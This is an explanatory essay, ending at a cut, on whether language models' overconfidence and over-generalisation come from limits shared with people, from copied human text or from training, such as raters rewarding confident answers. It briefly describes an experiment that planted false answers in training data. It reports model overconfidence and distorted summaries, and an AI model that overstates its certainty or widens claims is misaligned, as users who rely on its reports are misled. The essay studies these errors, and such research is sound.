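# Why language models make human-like reasoning errors: shared constraints, copied text or training

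## The two errors and the possible explanations

Large language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Many of their mistakes resemble those that psychologists have long studied in people. Two stand out, overconfidence and over-generalisation. Models tend to be surer of their answers than their record justifies, and they tend to draw conclusions that are broader than their evidence supports. Researchers disagree about the reason. People and models may work under the same limits, models may have absorbed human errors from human writing, or the methods that developers use to train models may produce errors that only look human.

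People can be asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains some figure, such as the length of the Nile. If they judged their own knowledge well, about nine in ten of these ranges would contain the right figure. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites experiments in which fewer than half did. A language model makes the same sort of mistake when it answers that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. This example comes from *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which plots stated confidence for six pairings of a model with a question set. Wrong answers in these plots have high confidence scores, and the scores do little to separate them from right answers.

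Medical research contains clear cases of over-generalisation. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, reviewed 533 studies from four leading medical journals. One team that ran a trial in the United States wrote that "it is generalizable for all adults aged 30 years or older with COVID-19". A trial in one country can support a claim about adults everywhere only if there is some reason to think that adults in other countries would respond similarly.

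Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give a matching example from a model. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease. The summary left out the dose, the 26-week period and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the quoted conclusion.

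### Overconfidence and its three forms

Suppose someone answers ten questions, says each time that she is 90% sure, and gets seven right. Her overconfidence is her average confidence (90%) minus her accuracy (70%), or 20 percentage points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to models. A negative result means underconfidence.

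A person can score zero on that measure and still be poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated person is right about 90% of the time when she says 90%, and about 60% of the time when she says 60%. Suppose someone answers another ten questions, claiming 100% confidence on five and 60% on the other five, and gets four right in each group. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 80%, so her overconfidence is zero, but her confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second. Researchers detect such errors by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence, measuring the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. This average, called the expected calibration error, is 20 points in this example.

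Recent models still show a gap between confidence and accuracy, though to different degrees. In the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's system gave a confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's system was nearly calibrated in one condition and mildly overconfident in another.

The word "overconfidence" covers three different things, which Moore and Healy separated with examples from a ten-item quiz:

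- **Overestimation** is an exaggerated view of one's own performance. A student believes that he answered five questions correctly and in fact answered three.
- **Overplacement** is an exaggerated view of one's standing among others. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class did better.
- **Overprecision** is excessive certainty that one's judgment is accurate. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five.

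The students in the last example thought their own scores were low. They were overprecise but did not overestimate anything, so calling all three forms "overconfidence" is confusing.

For one task in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to guess what 20 hand-drawn sketches depicted and then estimate how many guesses had been right. People averaged 12.38 correct and estimated 12.87, an overestimate of about half a sketch. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that the team tested in mid-2024, averaged 0.93 correct and estimated 14.40, an overestimate of more than 13 sketches.

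In most experiments, respondents say how sure they are of each answer instead of estimating their total score. They might be asked, for instance, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Anyone who is too sure of her answer both overestimates her chance of being right and is overprecise, and no analysis of the reply can separate the two errors. About 74% of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy counted had this design. Michael and colleagues also used it for models and acknowledge the limitation. When such tests find both people and models overconfident, they don't show which form of overconfidence the two share.

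### Over-generalisation

A conclusion over-generalises when it covers more people, cases or times than the evidence supports. A broad conclusion is not an error if it has enough support, since science depends on inference from samples to populations.

Writers can widen a claim without seeming to, and Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways of doing so. The first is to drop the quantity, which turns a result about some patients into a "generic", a statement such as "people with OCD benefit from CBT" that could refer to some, many or all of them. The second is to change the past tense to the present, which makes a result from one sample sound like a general fact. The third is to turn a description into advice. Writers can make all of these changes without using a false word, and a reader who has not seen the original cannot notice them.

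The studies of people and of models measure this error differently. Peters and colleagues checked whether medical researchers had limited their claims to the population they sampled, using nationality as the test, and found that 52.5% of the articles had not. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each model's summary with the original text, but did not check whether the text's own claims were justified. A model would therefore pass their test if it faithfully repeated an author's unjustified claim, but fail if it widened a cautious one, even if other evidence supported the wider version.

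Over-generalisation in this sense is a property of claims. Psychologists and computer scientists also use the word for applying a learned rule too widely, as when a child who has picked up the English past tense says "goed" without making any claim about English verbs. A model can likewise have a habit, such as a tendency to use general statements in every summary, that may lead it to make claims that are too broad. But a writer with no faulty rule about medicine can still write an overly broad sentence through haste or a wish to be brief, and many misapplied rules never lead to a general claim. Evidence about how learners over-apply rules is therefore relevant to overly broad claims only if the two are connected.

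### How developers train a model

The explanations refer to different stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict each next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly written by people. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the text that actually came next more probable. Truth affects these adjustments only indirectly. If most writers who begin a sentence in a certain way finish it with a common misconception, the misconception is the better prediction. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant.

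Several further steps, together known as *post-training*, turn the model into an assistant. *Instruction tuning* uses the same kind of learning on a smaller set of requests paired with suitable answers, written by people or other models. In *reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices as a score, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well. *Reinforcement learning on checkable answers* uses an automatic test instead of human judgement. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known solution, or writes code that has to pass a set of tests, and training makes successful attempts more probable. Developers rely heavily on this last method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

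People wrote most of the training text and many of the example answers, and they made all of the preference judgments, so knowing which stage of training produced a model's error does not settle whether the error has a human source.

### Three accounts and a null view

On the **shared-constraint account**, the same kind of limit separately causes the human error and the model error, so nothing needs to pass from people to models. The limit may be on information, computation or learning.

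Moore and Healy's theory of overestimation could apply to language models as well as people. Suppose a student expects to score five out of ten on a quiz, but leaves with a rough feeling that she scored three. Because that feeling may be partly wrong, her best estimate lies between the two. If she did score three, she has overestimated her score. After an easy quiz, the same reasoning makes her guess too low. The theory doesn't depend on vanity or on anything specific to the human brain. Michael and colleagues therefore expect models to show a similar "hard-easy effect", with overconfidence that grows with difficulty, if a model's stated confidence is also a noisy signal of its accuracy.

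According to the **copying account**, human errors appear in text, and models learn them from that text. For example, people tend to give their confidence in round numbers. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the confidence reports from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models. Michael and colleagues attribute the round numbers to imitation, which is the natural explanation because a computer can report 83% as easily as 80%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models similarly learn to over-generalise from scientific writing, which contains many over-generalisations.

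Copying and a shared limitation are different explanations, though both lead people and models to the same wrong answer. A model can copy an error that a limit of human memory first produced without having that limit itself, just as a pupil can copy a neighbour's wrong exam answer without sharing the neighbour's trouble with fractions. Removing the error from the training text should make it fade from the model if copying is the cause, but the error should persist if the model faces the constraint itself. Copying also requires the error to appear in the text in some form, so it cannot explain a mistake that people make only in private judgment.

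In the **training account**, the two errors have separate causes. Human overconfidence may come from motives such as self-regard, while model overconfidence comes from the prediction objective, the rewards or the grading. Peters and Chin-Yee sketch one version, in which the people who compare answers may prefer those that are confident and broadly applicable, so training favours confidence and breadth over caution. This counts as training rather than copying because a preference for confident answers is not itself overconfidence. A rater who is perfectly calibrated about her own knowledge could still reward a model for sounding sure.

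The training explanation is harder to separate from shared constraints. Employers and voters may reward confident people much as raters reward confident models, and if both situations are described abstractly enough, they have the same cause. The two explanations stay distinct only if "constraint" means a limit on what the reasoner can know, compute or learn, and excludes rewards for what it says. All three explanations can also be true at once, each accounting for part of an error.

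All three explanations assume that there is a likeness to explain. The **null view** denies this, or holds that the likeness is superficial. Two groups can both be overconfident on average while failing on different questions and for unrelated reasons. The measurements may also create the resemblance. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the ratings should total 100%. The average totals ranged from roughly 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own, and from roughly 135% to 243% when it appeared as the user's. Because the ratings shift so much with the attribution of the answer, comparing them with a person's stated belief is questionable. Still, the totals exceeded 100% under both attributions, so the choice of attribution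 cannot explain all of the excess.

Noise can support either the null view or the shared-constraint account, depending on where it arises. If the reasoner has only imprecise information about its own performance, as Moore and Healy's student does, the noise is a real limit on the reasoner and the resulting error is real. If the reasoner's information is precise and the noise comes from the questionnaire or the scoring, the apparent overconfidence is an artifact of the study. Both cases can produce the same averages.

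### Two questions about a common cause

A common cause is one factor that produces two effects and so explains why they occur together. Philosophers of science add a precise condition on probabilities. In the study of reasoning errors, the term can refer to a single cause of the same error in people and models, or to a single cause of several different errors in one reasoner. For example, whatever makes a model overconfident might also make it over-generalise.

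Moore and Healy faced the second question when they studied overconfidence. They observe that researchers routinely assume overestimation, overplacement and overprecision have the same psychological cause. Yet on hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores while ranking themselves below others. In one experiment they cite, participants gave themselves an average 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the plants of the Amazon. A general tendency to flatter oneself would raise both judgments. Moore and Healy instead attribute both errors to imperfect information. In their account, people know their own performance poorly and other people's even less well, so on a hard quiz they overestimate their own score and overestimate everyone else's even more. One cause can therefore push two errors in opposite directions, and errors that increase together may have separate causes.

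Whether overconfidence and over-generalisation share a cause in models is a separate question from whether models and people make each error for the same reason. If raters' preference for confident, widely applicable answers causes both errors in models, that does not explain why people make them. If noisy self-knowledge causes overconfidence in both people and models, over-generalisation may still have a different cause in each.

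## The case for constraints that people and models share

### Overlooked ways of being wrong

In *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (Moore, 2022), the psychologist Don Moore argues that overprecision, or being too sure that one is right, comes from failing to consider all the ways one could be wrong. When there are many, a reasoner will seldom think of them all, and leaving some out makes it too confident. Moore means the theory to cover artificial agents as well as people.

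Suppose eight problems could make a traveller miss her flight. Each has a 5% chance and, to keep the sum simple, no two ever happen on the same day, so her chance of catching the flight is 60%. She thinks of only three of the problems and estimates her chance at 85%. Her estimate is 25 points too high, which is the combined probability of the five problems she overlooked, even though she judged the other three correctly and wasn't engaging in wishful thinking. If problems could coincide, the excess would be the probability that at least one overlooked problem happens and none of the three she considered does.

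On this theory, overprecision should shrink when something brings the alternatives to mind. Moore says this explains why question format affects overprecision so much. A multiple-choice question shows the respondent some of the alternatives, but when she is asked for a range that she is 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, she has to think of reasons for doubt herself.

An experiment in *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision* (2025) fits the theory. People looked at a scatterplot, predicted values outside it, and estimated how far off their predictions might be. A prediction could be wrong because the points scattered widely around the trend or because the person had assumed the wrong trend. People's stated uncertainty responded more to the scatter than to doubt about the trend, and they were more overprecise when the trend was more uncertain. They seem to have allowed for scatter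 around the trend they assumed but neglected the chance that the trend itself was wrong.

The evidence on artificial systems is less direct. In *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans*, Wang, Thai and Moore found that image-recognition systems are also too sure of their most confident labels, averaging 90% confidence and 63% accuracy. Michael and colleagues point out that people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong, and see a parallel in reasoning language models. On questions about human lifespans, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for six chat models. But developers also trained the two groups differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reflection.

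Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for five weighted estimates instead of one. Only one of the 45 tests planned in advance found an effect larger than the minimum Jhang had set as being of interest, and in that test the error increased. The result shows that generating more candidates is not enough to improve a model's judgment. It doesn't refute Moore, because giving five estimates of the same number is different from giving five reasons why an answer could be wrong.

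Moore's theory also needs more than a limit on how many possibilities a reasoner can list. If the traveller knew that she usually overlooks more than half of the risk, she could lower her estimate to compensate. Overprecision results only if she also fails to allow for what she has left out. Frequent feedback should teach people to make this allowance, but according to *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, the error persists, which suggests that feedback only partly corrects it. The failure may be a human habit. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) describe a case in vision where people's confidence changes but their accuracy does not, and the most common explanation is that confidence neglects evidence against the chosen answer. A model cannot list every way of being wrong either, but it need not share that habit.

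Neglect also cannot explain the whole hard-easy effect. Overlooking ways of being wrong can only raise confidence, but both people and models are underconfident on easy questions. Michael and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to noisy confidence. They identify a further source of overconfidence in "unknown unknowns", relevant facts that a model lacks with no sign that they are missing.

A reasoner with limited information can look overconfident without having reasoned badly. Someone may have good grounds to be 80% sure of each answer and still get only 60% right on a test full of trick questions. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong past judgments were but a flawed guide to how rational they were. If people and models take the same misleading test, the questions may make both look overconfident.

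### Shortcuts that save computation

Limited computation could also produce shared errors. Resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths set out in 2019, evaluates a method of reasoning by its accuracy and by the time and effort it takes. By this standard, cognitive biases can be the optimal strategies for a reasoner with finite resources, according to the summary in *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026).

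Suppose someone hears a number that is 80 miles off the true length of a river and starts her own estimate from it. Each round of thought halves the remaining error, but takes effort that she counts as equal to six miles of error. She does best to stop after three rounds, when her error is 10 miles and her effort counts as 18, for a total of 28. The total is 32 after two rounds and 29 after four. Her estimate therefore stays 10 miles from the truth, on the side of the number she heard. She cannot correct it by adding or subtracting 10 miles, because she does not know whether that number was too high or too low. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting number *anchoring*.

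If each round counted as only half a mile of error, she should continue for seven rounds and would miss by about 0.6 miles. The bias almost disappears when computation takes little effort, which makes it hard to extend the explanation to machines. Griffiths (2020) traces distinctive features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*. A person learns from less than a million hours of experience, thinks with a single brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy what it has learned into anyone else's. Developers can give a machine more data and computation, and can copy what one system has learned into another. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early language model, on over 400 billion words and word fragments, which would take one person more than 5,000 years to speak.

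Different limits lead to different methods. Computers can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest solution in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. Griffiths concludes that machines that don't share all the human limits may lack the traits people associate with human intelligence. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark for biases in language models, makes the stronger claim that statistical correlations in training data produce the models' biases, while evolution and limited resources shaped the human ones. This claim is a caution about the word "bias", not a result of the experiments.

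Explaining an error by a shared constraint therefore requires naming a limit, showing that it binds both people and models, and showing that the error follows from it. Models do have computational limits. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, and training can only find the best predictions possible with that amount. But people have different limits, which can favour different shortcuts, as they do with the Rubik's cube.

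Wu and colleagues propose a more specific shared limit, that people and models both process information in sequence. When a language model reads a passage, its representation of each word can depend only on that word and earlier ones, so earlier words can affect the representations of later words but not the reverse. People also interpret speech as it arrives. Wu and colleagues derive theorems showing that a model of this kind must be sensitive to the order of its input to some degree, and that its answer always contains some information about an irrelevant number placed before the question.

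They tested the idea on 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, by placing an irrelevant number in one of eight positions in a passage. The size of the anchoring effect fitted an exponential decline from the first position to the last better than it fitted the alternatives they tried. They also tested 289 people, who were more strongly anchored when the number came before the background information than after it.

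Wu and colleagues predicted an effect in people of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations and reported 0.52. But the averages and spreads they give imply an effect of nearly 0.8 by the usual formula, above the predicted range. The prediction also depends little on the language models. The part of the prediction formula that uses the models' rate of decline comes to about 0.05, and a scaling factor has to multiply it by 7 to 11 to reach the predicted range. The researchers set that factor from earlier studies of human anchoring.

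Their second human experiment counts against a shared limit, because it ties the effect in people to working memory. They asked 175 people to remember either two digits or six while making estimates. Remembering six digits increased the advantage of early anchors, and the advantage was smaller in people with better working memory. Human working memory holds about four items. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind these models, do not have this limit.

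Sequential processing still gives both people and models a reason to be sensitive to order. The theorems establish that a number has some influence on the estimate, but not that it must pull the estimate towards itself, or by how much. To remove the effect of order exactly, a model would have to average its answers over every order, or 40,320 orders for eight items. But by Wu and colleagues' formula, 25 random orders would reduce the typical remaining error to ten percentage points or less, and 2,500 would reduce it to one or less. The computation needed to remove the bias exactly therefore doesn't show that leaving it in place is optimal.

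### The Bayesian sampler

In 2020, the psychologists Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed a more exact theory of human probability judgments, the Bayesian sampler. Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain by thinking of five days, and all five are wet. Five days are too few to conclude that rain is certain, so she combines them with a *prior*, an expectation she held before thinking of any days. A prior that favours neither high nor low probabilities pulls her judgment towards one half.

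Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the formula. Let θ be the probability implied by what the person knows, N the number of samples she draws, and β the strength of the prior. Then

average judgment = [N / (N + 2β)] × θ + β / (N + 2β).

With five samples and β equal to 1, which means treating every probability as equally likely beforehand, the average judgment is 79% for an event with an underlying probability of 90%, 21% for one at 10%, and 50% for one at 50%. With 50 samples, the average judgment for the event at 90% would be 88%, so the pull toward 50% weakens with more samples.

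The theory also predicts which rules of probability people will break, and human judgments follow the predicted pattern. Suppose the underlying probability of rain is 30%, that of a cold day without rain is 20%, and that of a day with rain or cold is 50%, so the two parts add up to the whole. The sampler's average judgments are about 36%, 29% and 50%, so the parts exceed the whole by about 14 points. This happens because the prior adds the same amount, β / (N + 2β), to each judgment, and one side of the equation has two judgments while the other has one. When both sides have the same number of judgments, the additions cancel. When one side has two more than the other, the expected excess doubles to about 29 points.

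Zhu and Griffiths looked for the same pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about political and social developments, such as Greece leaving the European Union. They used separate prompts to ask for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. The models' answers broke the rules in the human pattern, with larger violations where the numbers of judgments were less equal. When the researchers repeated each prompt five times, the answers varied most for probabilities near one half, as human judgments do and as the sampler predicts. Larger models gave more consistent answers that broke the rules less, though no model's answers followed them perfectly.

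A rival theory by Costello and Watts predicts much the same. They propose that people remember cases and sometimes misread them. These random errors pull judgments towards one half without any prior. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) applies this theory to the finding that people's estimates for the parts of an event usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and that the excess grows with the number of parts. Zhu and Griffiths concede that their models' answers do not distinguish the two theories. They prefer the sampler because of a mathematical link between predicting text and Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner combines a prior with evidence.

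That link does not show that a language model works from few samples. The derivation assumes that the order of observations does not matter, which Zhu and Griffiths admit may not strictly hold for words, and that the model truthfully reports an underlying probability. The prompt takes the place of the samples, and the experiment does not measure a limit on their number. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the pattern comes from training models to predict the next word. If so, people show the pattern because they draw few samples, and models show it because of their prediction objective, which fits the training account. Copying could also produce the pattern, because the training text contains human probability judgments that are already biased towards one half.

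Later studies give little support to a limit on computation. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models obeyed the law of total probability, which says that the chance of an event must equal the average of its chances under each possible condition, weighted by how likely that condition is. The most and least coherent models differed by a factor of about 4.5. Persistent violations were confined to particular items and unrelated to how long the models reasoned. If the cause were too few samples, longer reasoning should help, and if it were a fixed prior, all items should be distorted in a regular way. Recent models may also break the rules of probability less often than people do. Jhang cites a 2026 comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments violated them, compared with 58.5% of human judgments.

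The sampling theory also assumes that a consistent set of probabilities underlies the inconsistent answers, but it is doubtful that a language model has one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency as something researchers must establish before they can interpret a model's answers as the result of Bayesian inference.

Even if the sampler described models correctly, it would explain only part of their overconfidence. It pulls estimates towards 50%, which makes a reasoner less sure of probable answers, but the OpenAI system in the audit described earlier was nearly certain of its answers and overconfident. The sampler could produce overconfidence only on questions where the reasoner is more likely to be wrong than right. It also cannot explain the largest totals in the experiment where models rated four competing options. With no samples, it would rate each option at 50%, for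 a total of 200%, but some of the models' average totals were far higher.

### Learning from limited data

The sampler's pull towards one half is a systematic error, but it can make judgments more accurate. If every underlying probability is equally likely, a reasoner with five samples and no prior has an average squared error of 0.033. Adding the prior lowers this to 0.024. The prior increases the error for an event with a probability of 90%, but it reduces the error by more for events nearer 50%.

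Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. *Bias* is how far the average of a learner's estimates, over many possible samples, would be from the true value. *Variance* measures how much the estimates would change from one sample to another. The expected squared error of a prediction is the square of the bias plus the variance, plus any error due to randomness in the outcome. A learner can often reduce variance by accepting some bias, and this usually lowers the total error when there are few data.

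The same trade-off can justify using a false generalisation. Suppose 60% of patients at a clinic recover after a treatment, while the rate across a hundred patients at other clinics is 50%. If a doctor at the clinic estimated its recovery rate from only four of its patients, her estimate would have no bias but a variance of 0.06. If she used the general rate instead, her bias would be ten percentage points, or 0.01 when squared, and the variance would be only 0.0025. The general rate is wrong about her clinic, but its expected squared error, 0.0125, is less than a quarter of the error from using four patients. Once she has results from about 20 of her own patients, they give a better estimate than the general rate.

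Any finite set of observations fits many rules that disagree about the next case, so every learner needs something besides the data to choose between them. Griffiths uses *inductive bias* to mean any influence on a learner's conclusions other than the data. He suggests that evolution gave people some of these biases, much as pretraining prepares a model before it learns a particular task.

Finite data therefore constrain both people and models, though the amounts differ greatly. GPT-3's 400 billion words and word fragments still contained little about obscure people or rare diseases, and on such subjects a model, like a person, must rely on what is true of similar cases. This may be why a model took the politician Henry Feilden for an architect, though nobody has shown that scarce data caused that mistake. People and models both need an inductive bias, but their biases may differ, so they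 could generalize differently from the same data and make different mistakes. We should expect both to make errors where data are scarce, but not necessarily the same ones.

The case for a constraint that people and models share is strongest for incomplete information, which includes both the possibilities that a reasoner overlooks in Moore's theory and the cases that a learner has never encountered. The case for sequential processing is weaker and applies only to the effects of order. No one has shown that models share the sparse sampling or the need to save effort that would explain human shortcuts.

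Even incomplete information is a poor explanation for over-generalisation when that means making claims broader than the evidence. The model that summarized the dulaglutide trial left out details that were in the text it was given. The medical researchers who wrote about adults everywhere knew they had sampled one country. Scarce data can justify the doctor in using the general recovery rate as her best guess, but she could still say that it came from other clinics.

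## The case that models copy human errors from human text

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose 70 of every 100 writers give the same wrong answer to a question and 30 give the right one. For each writer, training penalises the model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that writer's answer. A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives it only 10% is closer to the truth, but its average penalty is 1.64, so training pushes models towards the common mistake.

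If models copy errors from human text, a better model may reproduce some human mistakes more faithfully instead of making fewer of them. Copying can also explain habits that serve no purpose in a machine, such as stating confidence in multiples of five.

### The erotetic theory of reasoning

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, extend the argument from false statements to faulty reasoning. They rely on the erotetic ("concerning questions") theory, which Koralus and others developed to explain how people reason. It holds that people treat incoming information as raising a question and try to settle that question as directly as they can.

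Suppose a hand of cards includes either an ace and a queen or a king and a jack, and perhaps other cards as well. One of the cards is an ace. What follows? In several studies, most people concluded that there is a queen. The theory explains their answer in three steps:

1. The first sentence raises a question with two possible answers: the hand has an ace and a queen, or it has a king and a jack. The reasoner keeps both open.
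2. The second sentence mentions an ace. Only the ace-and-queen answer mentions one too, so the reasoner takes the question as settled and drops the king and jack.
3. The remaining answer includes a queen, so she concludes that there is a queen.

The fallacy occurs at the second step. The king-and-jack answer leaves open whether there is an ace, so learning that there is one does not rule that answer out. A hand with an ace, a king and a jack but no queen makes both sentences true.

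The same procedure also produces valid conclusions. A reasoner who hears "If there is an ace, there is a king" asks whether the hand has an ace and a king or has no ace. Learning that there is an ace rules out the second possibility, so the reasoner correctly concludes that there is a king.

She could avoid the fallacy by asking another question before answering the first. If she asks whether a hand with a king and a jack might also have an ace, she has to consider two versions of that hand, one with an ace and one without. When she then learns that there is an ace, two possible hands fit, and only one of them has a queen, so she no longer concludes that there is a queen. The valid conclusion about the king would hold whatever further question of this kind she asked. In the theory, this stability is called *erotetic equilibrium*, and conclusions that have it are guaranteed to be correct,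 but reaching it often takes too much effort.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder version. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? About 60% of people say yes, because Sally's king matches the first possibility and they drop the second. The correct answer is no, because John could have a queen and Sally both a king and a jack, while Mary has no ace.

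The theory also predicts that sentence order matters. If people hear about the ace first, there is no question yet for it to answer, so they should commit the fallacy less often, and experiments confirm that they do.

### Learning fallacies from correct reasoning

If one procedure produces both good and bad conclusions, a model might learn the bad ones from text that is mostly correct. From thousands of valid if-then arguments, it could learn to keep whichever possibility matches the latest information, and that habit would give the wrong answer in the card problem. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica contrast this with the view that each mistake comes from its own rule of thumb.

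Three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each answered 61 problems in logic, probability and decision-making. GPT-3 produced the fallacy predicted by the theory on 18% of the problems, GPT-3.5 on 33% and GPT-4 on 34%. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers than GPT-3, 64% against 56%. Both shares could rise because other kinds of mistake almost disappeared. The percentages imply that predicted fallacies made up 11 of GPT-3's 27 wrong answers and 21 of GPT-4's 22. GPT-4 also showed the order effect in a card problem, committing the fallacy only when the two possibilities came first.

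We would expect this pattern if better prediction removes a model's own errors and leaves the human ones. But Koralus and Wang-Maścianica took their problems from a book about the theory, and many were known to mislead people, so human-like mistakes were the most likely to appear. A broader measure, which also counted fallacies that a model endorsed when asked about them directly, rose from 26% for GPT-3 to 36% for GPT-4, but the rise was not statistically significant. OpenAI had not published enough about the models for researchers to separate the effects of size, data and post-training.

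A second experiment gave mixed results. If models commit fallacies by settling questions too early, telling them to consider more questions should help. An instruction to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives prevented 14 of GPT-3.5's 17 fallacies, while an instruction simply to reason step by step prevented four. For GPT-3 and GPT-4, the first instruction worked no better than the second.

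The argument also has a gap. Valid if-then arguments fit the correct rule as well as they fit the faulty shortcut, so something else must lead a model to the shortcut. The training text may also show people drawing the invalid conclusion, in which case the model has copied a human error. Or the shortcut may be easier to learn, which would be an inductive bias and belong to the shared-constraint account. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Richardson and colleagues, who later applied the theory to 38 models, do not claim a mechanism but mention two possibilities. Stronger models may learn from more examples of fallacious human reasoning, or post-training may make models reason alike.

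### Answers, habits and expressions of certainty

Models could copy three things from human text: a wrong answer, the habit of reasoning that produces it, or the way people express certainty. Showing that a model copied each one would require different evidence.

A wrong answer is the easiest kind of copied error to look for. Many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a model could repeat the claim because it appears in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that could find the claim there. Within seconds, the tool searches the full training data of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for exact matches with the model's output. The data for the largest version contain 4.6 trillion words and word fragments. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output,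 and none of their examples is a reasoning error.

Experiments that add false answers to the training data give stronger evidence of a cause. In one such experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), the models gave the false answers on all 55 test prompts, even on 11 that included the truth. Yet the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. It also correctly answered 10 of 11 questions about the same facts in reverse. A model can evidently copy an answer without adopting a wider false belief, although the experiment changed several features of training at once.

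A model can also learn an error from training text that doesn't contain the error. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence about a successful singer born in New York. Adding that he never watched *The Lion King* made OLMo more likely to name Elton John, who wasn't born there but composed songs for the film. Sun and colleagues searched for words in prompts that reliably triggered such errors, then counted how often training documents containing the trigger also contained the wrong answer. This frequency had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger produced the error. Because those documents can be accurate, tracing an error to them doesn't show that a person made it first.

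A habit of reasoning is harder to find in training text than a specific answer because it can appear with any subject. Richardson and colleagues put their problems into invented settings, such as an alchemist's notes on "cosmic dust" and "vital mercury". A model that commits the card fallacy in these settings is unlikely to have copied the answer, but it could have copied the habit. To test this, researchers would have to find passages where writers face arguments of the same form, count how many draw the invalid conclusion, and retrain the model without those passages.

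No published study seems to have traced a classic reasoning fallacy to particular training documents. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) identifies pretraining as the main source of the 32 cognitive biases it examined. But pretraining includes the prediction objective as well as the text, so this result does not establish that models copy the biases from the text.

People who write encyclopaedia entries usually know their subject and seldom express doubt. A model that adopts their tone on subjects it knows little about will be overconfident, even if they were not. To show that a model had copied overconfidence from human writers, researchers would need to find that the writers were often wrong when they claimed to be certain, and that training the model without such passages made it better calibrated.

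Existing evidence does not go that far. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports findings suggesting that models' confidence scores mimic the language of the training text instead of reflecting real uncertainty. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace the scores to training documents. They asked models a question and then the probability that their answer was right. They retrieved one set of training documents that resembled the question and answer, and another that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply. They estimated a document's influence by checking whether training on it would adjust the model in the same direction as training on the exchange itself.

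In the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, documents that used words like "confidence", whatever their topic, were more influential than documents about the question in about 56% of comparisons. In two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, the documents about the question were more influential, in about 59% and 54% of comparisons. Post-training generally did not change which type was more influential. When Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the calculation, the results hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the method detects little that is specific to the confidence score.

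### When the text contains both the error and its correction

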